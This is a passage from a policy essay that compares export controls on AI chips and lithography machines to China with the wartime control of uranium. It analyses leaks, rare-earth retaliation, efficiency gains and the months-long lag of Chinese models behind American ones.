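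IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales. Supporters of the bill reply that ASML will lose those sales anyway. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use the machines to build up its own industry and then push ASML out. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, thinks a ban would make that happen sooner.

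Both could be right, since a ban can speed up Chinese toolmakers while China still loses several years of production. The outcome depends mainly on servicing. If machines soon start producing misaligned layers without ASML's maintenance, SMIC would suffer long before any Chinese machine could make up for the loss. But one lithography expert quoted by Hindustan Times expects Aishengna, the Chinese maker of immersion machines, to take over the servicing, hire ASML's local staff and learn from the machines.

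A ban would also affect products unrelated to AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. It could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Ordinary memory chips, which are already expensive, are made with the same machines.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill requiring location tracking for exported AI chips. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had also softened the section on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted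 machines but would not face an outright ban. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Retaliation through raw materials

The Soviet Union had no good way to punish Belgium or Canada for selling uranium only to the West, but China can punish the countries that deny it chips by withholding several metals they depend on it for.

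In August 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips and in fibre optics. In December 2024, a day after the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls, China banned the export of both metals to the United States. In 2025 it extended licensing to many rare earths, the metals in the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in electric cars, missiles and factory machinery.

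This pressure has had some effect. In autumn 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have closed a known gap by extending its restrictions to the subsidiaries of Chinese firms on its lists. Beijing responded with much broader controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met, each side suspended its newest measures for a year. China got the American rule postponed by threatening to withhold materials.

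In 2026 a dispute over a European supplier to ASML led the EU to consider lifting a sanction on a Chinese firm. According to IO+, China has also adopted decrees this year under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML may have to break either American or Chinese law.

China's hold on these metals resembles the Trust's hold on uranium more than ASML's position does. Rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, and gallium and germanium are by-products of refining aluminium and zinc. China dominates the supply mostly because it refines these metals cheaply and on a large scale. Other countries could build refineries within several years if they accepted higher costs, so China's hold should weaken if China uses it often. Until then, China can make a denying government hesitate before each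 new control.

### Whether governments could close the leaks

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, takes the leaks as evidence that the policy cannot work on its own. It argues that high demand for AI makes smuggling profitable and enforcement difficult, and that Chinese developers have adapted to having fewer chips by making their models more efficient. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It also says that inconsistent American policy makes planning difficult for the Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese companies that have to follow it.

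The inconsistency supports the defenders of the controls as much as their critics. If Washington licensed H200s, allowed foreign data centres to rent chips to Chinese companies and left ASML free to service DUV machines, then much of the leakage resulted from policies that governments can change. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised the three bills as a ban on sending chips to China, a ban on sending the equipment to make them, and a tag on every chip that leaves the United States.

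| Route to computing power | Who could close it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200 sales | Washington, Beijing or Nvidia | American rule still allows them; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Chips rented in foreign data centres | Washington | Licence required above a low limit since November |
| New DUV machines | The Hague and Tokyo, or Washington by extending its own law | Some models need a licence; wider ban before Congress |
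| Servicing of DUV machines | The same governments | Still allowed; Congress may require American permission |
| Smuggled chips | No single government completely | Tracking bill before Congress |

The defenders are right that the leaks on most of these routes were a choice. The clearest example is the rule on rented chips, which the Commerce Department issued without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Chip tracking is another example. Nvidia and other companies had argued that it was untested and might not be feasible, but at the end of November Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use Nvidia's own tracking software, Eastland reports.

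But governments can also reopen a leak, and they have recurring reasons to do so. Sales bring in money, licences are useful in trade negotiations, and allies want concessions. Congress had stalled on the bills for more than a year before a scandal about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive gave them momentum. A policy tightened because of a scandal could be relaxed when people lose interest. The MATCH Act would make that harder by writing the equipment controls into law, so that a president could no longer drop them alone. The Amuse on X opinion piece objects that this would leave the president less to offer allies in return for their help.

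The EUV ban has been much steadier. It has lasted since 2019 under two American presidents and three Dutch prime ministers, through the same trade disputes that repeatedly changed the rules for Nvidia's chips. It is easier to maintain than the chip controls because ASML is the only seller and has more orders than it can fill, and because each machine is far too large to smuggle unnoticed. Chips are small and numerous, and thousands of customers around the world have them.

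If China needs until 2033 to 2035 to produce EUV machines in volume, the ban has to survive at least two more American presidential elections, in 2028 and 2032. Its record so far gives it a fair chance. The rules on finished chips, however, have changed direction several times in two years, so no particular version of them can be counted on to last that long.

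## How much must be denied, and for how long

Some finished chips get past the export rules, and the rules keep changing, so China will probably always get some compute. How much that matters depends on what denial is for. If the aim is to keep a rival from crossing a threshold, such as testing a first bomb, denial fails once the rival has collected enough of the input, however slowly. Denial meant to keep the rival behind can work even if the rival gets some of the input every year, as long as the denying side gets much more.

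Supporters of the chip controls mostly want to keep China behind. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues for restricting exports of powerful chips because this maximises the American advantage in compute. That advantage can be large even if China has a good deal of compute of its own.

### The fixed amount a bomb needs

The Trust had a harder task because a rival needed only enough uranium for a first bomb. Groves thought an atomic project needed a working stock of 100 tons, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of uranium that the Trust bought in its largest early contract in the Congo.

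Beyond the threshold, quantity mattered less. By the end of 1949 the United States had made about 50 times as much plutonium as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet test had already ended the American monopoly. A larger arsenal still had military value, so quantity matters to some extent for bombs too.

### What more compute buys

Compute determines how large a model a developer can train, how many copies of it can run, and how many experiments researchers can try before settling on a design. There is no obvious point at which a developer has enough compute.

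Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly described such a shortage to investors in 2026. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) covers the minutes of the meeting. According to these minutes, Liang said that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, the learned numbers a model uses for each piece of output, while China's best have tens of billions. He said DeepSeek, which had just raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all of that money on compute. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Fortune (2026) notes that Bloomberg had not verified posts about a transcript of the meeting. A founder who is raising money also has a reason to blame problems on a lack of resources.

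AI might nevertheless have a decisive threshold of its own. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that progress in AI could upset the balance of power between countries, for example by giving one of them a decisive military advantage. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction from AI, and they would prefer an international halt over a race. In their scenario of an American national project, they list keeping a lead in AI and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges, so they don't assume that the leader would automatically gain such an advantage.

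If a threshold is decisive, how long denial must last depends on why it is decisive. An ability such as designing a biological weapon is dangerous in anyone's hands, even if a rival acquires it late, so denial has to last indefinitely. If the first country to reach the threshold can stop everyone else, denial only has to last until the country imposing it gets there, and a lead of a few months might be enough. The bomb was not decisive in this second way, since the United States had it alone for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. AI could turn out differently, but there is little evidence either way.

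### How long plutonium and chips stay useful

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a bomb's core loses only about 0.14% of its plutonium-239 to decay in 50 years. Weapons need maintenance, but a state that has made plutonium can keep it for decades. Once the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its first bombs, denying it more ore could not deprive it of those bombs.

AI chips are out of date within a few years. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock of compute grows at that rate, a country that has 10% of it and gets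 no more chips will see its share fall to 4% after one year, 1.6% after two and 0.6% after three.

Old chips fall behind even faster at running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The world's capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, presumably because newer chips have better memory and faster connections.

A temporary lapse in the chip controls is therefore less serious than a leak of uranium. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The effect would be large, but if the sales then stopped, China's share of the world's computing power would shrink as other countries kept buying chips.

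However, the ageing of chips helps only a government that wants to keep its rival behind. An old chip does as many calculations per second as it did when new, and developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. A rival trying to reach a fixed level of ability therefore needs fewer of the same chips every year.

### The falling compute requirement

Better training methods, model designs and data all reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), citing a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, puts the reduction at about threefold a year, so a model as good as last year's best needs about a third of the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

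*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check. It identifies models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute, and calculates the reduction per year. The reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The researchers consider this method quite unreliable because they had so little data. Short intervals can also distort the results badly. If a model used a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, the method would imply a yearly reduction of 5¹²-fold, or more than 240 million-fold.

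These rates show how long a country with less compute needs to reach a fixed level. A rival with one tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present models once efficiency has improved tenfold. At 3 times a year, that takes:

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 6 each year, a rival can reach that level with a tenth of the original compute after about 1.3 years. If it falls by a factor of 10, this takes one year. The rival needs no extra chips. Denying compute therefore cannot keep a large country from any fixed level of ability for very long, even if nothing leaks. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but far more slowly.

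But the leader will have advanced further by the time the rival gets there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate it grows about 29-fold in 2.1 years, and the leader also benefits from the improvements in efficiency. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures ability by combining the results of many tests into one score. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would be 29 points in 2.1 years. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, which OpenAI released 29 months earlier.

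A rival reaches today's level sooner if its own compute is growing. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute increases it fivefold a year, as the leader does, and efficiency improves threefold a year, the rival's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It then stays log 10 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months, behind the leader.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to reach today's frontier with a fixed tenth of the leader's compute | Lag if both sides' compute grows 5 times a year |
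|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 7 months |

This calculation is crude because it assumes that the rival learns of every improvement as soon as the leader does, that both sides put the same share of their compute into their largest training run, and that nothing else affects how good a model is. Its result can still be compared with the measured gaps.

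### The gap in compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The figures date from October 2026, are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production, and include the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China a smaller share, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25%.

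Smuggling may explain much of the difference, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share from about 5% to about 8%. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so they can use more than they own.

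The gap between individual data centres is larger. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This matters because a developer usually wants to train its largest model in one place.

### The gap in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than you might expect from the compute figures. Epoch AI, CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and Britain's AI Security Institute have each estimated the lag in months, the last in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Some of these estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. That is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are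 American.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

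With a sevenfold gap in compute, the crude formula gives a lag of about nine months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about seven months if it improves sixfold. Both are close to the measured lags, though this may be partly luck. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, so national totals are a poor guide to what each developer has.

The lag also depends a good deal on the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's private software engineering test, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, intentionally or not, so the eight-month estimate is probably more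 reliable for V4 Pro.

The contrast was even sharper in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In tests on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never took full control by running its own code, but the best American models did so on an average of 20.

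The results of the simulated attack can also be judged both by degree and against a threshold. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven out of ten, so K3's success rate is well behind theirs. But for anyone worried about the first freely downloadable model that can break into a small, weakly defended network by itself, K3 has crossed the threshold, at least in a simulation with no active defenders.

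UK AISI's cyber results suggest that the gap on cyber tasks is narrowing, since the institute had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute says that these results do not support conclusions about other abilities.

### Why a large gap in compute produces a small gap in models

A sevenfold deficit in compute amounts to less than a year's delay, mostly because the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls by two thirds or more each year while developers keep adding chips.

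Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about 86 times less training compute than xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, yet it scored slightly higher on the Capabilities Index. The comparison is favorable to Kimi K2.5 because Grok 4 was inefficient even by American standards. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less compute than GPT-5 and scored two points lower. The compute figures for both American models are speculative.

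Better data can save compute too. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute at Stanford University, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a small open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute credits careful selection of the training data, including removing duplicates.

Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, as Fortune (2026) suggested in April. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's results to better memory management and to synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI models. Having fewer chips may still leave China worse off, because with more compute its developers could apply the same methods to larger models and test more of their ideas.

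Chinese developers can also learn from American ones. Researchers publish many of their methods, and a developer that knows a technique works can skip some of the failed experiments that led to it. Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyber tasks than its other results would suggest. This is plausible, because American companies' safeguards block many dangerous requests and the blocked answers would be missing from the training data, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot used distillation.

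If imitation accounts for much of China's progress, the small gap between Chinese and American models is weaker evidence of what China could do alone. An imitator may stay a few months behind for years without being able to overtake the leader. The record so far fits this pattern, since every model to set a new top score on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

### What the gap in compute still limits

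In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year. The prediction was somewhat too early, but the commentary's main argument did not depend on it. That argument was that the United States would keep a large advantage in total compute, which would matter for the economy and national security even if the two countries' best models were equally good.

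A model is trained once, but running it uses compute every time somebody gives it a task. A country with seven times as many chips as another can therefore run many more copies of the same model. If AI systems do a growing share of programming, research and military analysis, the number of copies may matter more than a few months' difference in model quality.

Commercial results are consistent with this, though they are weak evidence. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Lower prices partly explain the gap. In UK AISI's tests, a long cyberattack exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

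A shortage of compute also limits experiments. According to the DeepSeek minutes, the company is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and has about a twentieth of their computing power, but hopes to narrow its lag to between three and six months despite the controls. For that ratio of computing power, the formula gives a lag of about 13 months if efficiency improves threefold each year. To reach its goal, DeepSeek would probably need more chips or faster improvements in efficiency than its competitors.

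### How much delay additional denial would buy

Tightening the controls lengthens the lag, but with sharply diminishing returns. If efficiency improves threefold a year and both sides' compute grows fivefold a year, each further tenfold cut in China's relative compute adds only about 10 months. Widening the gap from sevenfold to seventyfold would increase the lag from about 9 months to 19. Keeping China's models three years behind would take a gap of more than 3,000-fold ((3 × 5)³ = 3,375).

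No plausible set of controls could produce a gap of that size. Huawei's output may fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, but China also has foreign chips and will probably keep obtaining some. To lead by several years in model quality, a government would have to slow the spread of methods and model outputs as well as chips. Chip controls affect the number of copies a country can run more directly, because a tenfold cut in compute means about a tenth as many copies of the same model.

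These figures would change if growth in compute slowed. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, partly because they have taken a larger share of it, and that this cannot continue forever. If both sides' training compute grew only 2.5 times a year, a sevenfold gap would correspond to a lag of about 12 months instead of 9. China would be further behind in time, but models would also improve less each month.
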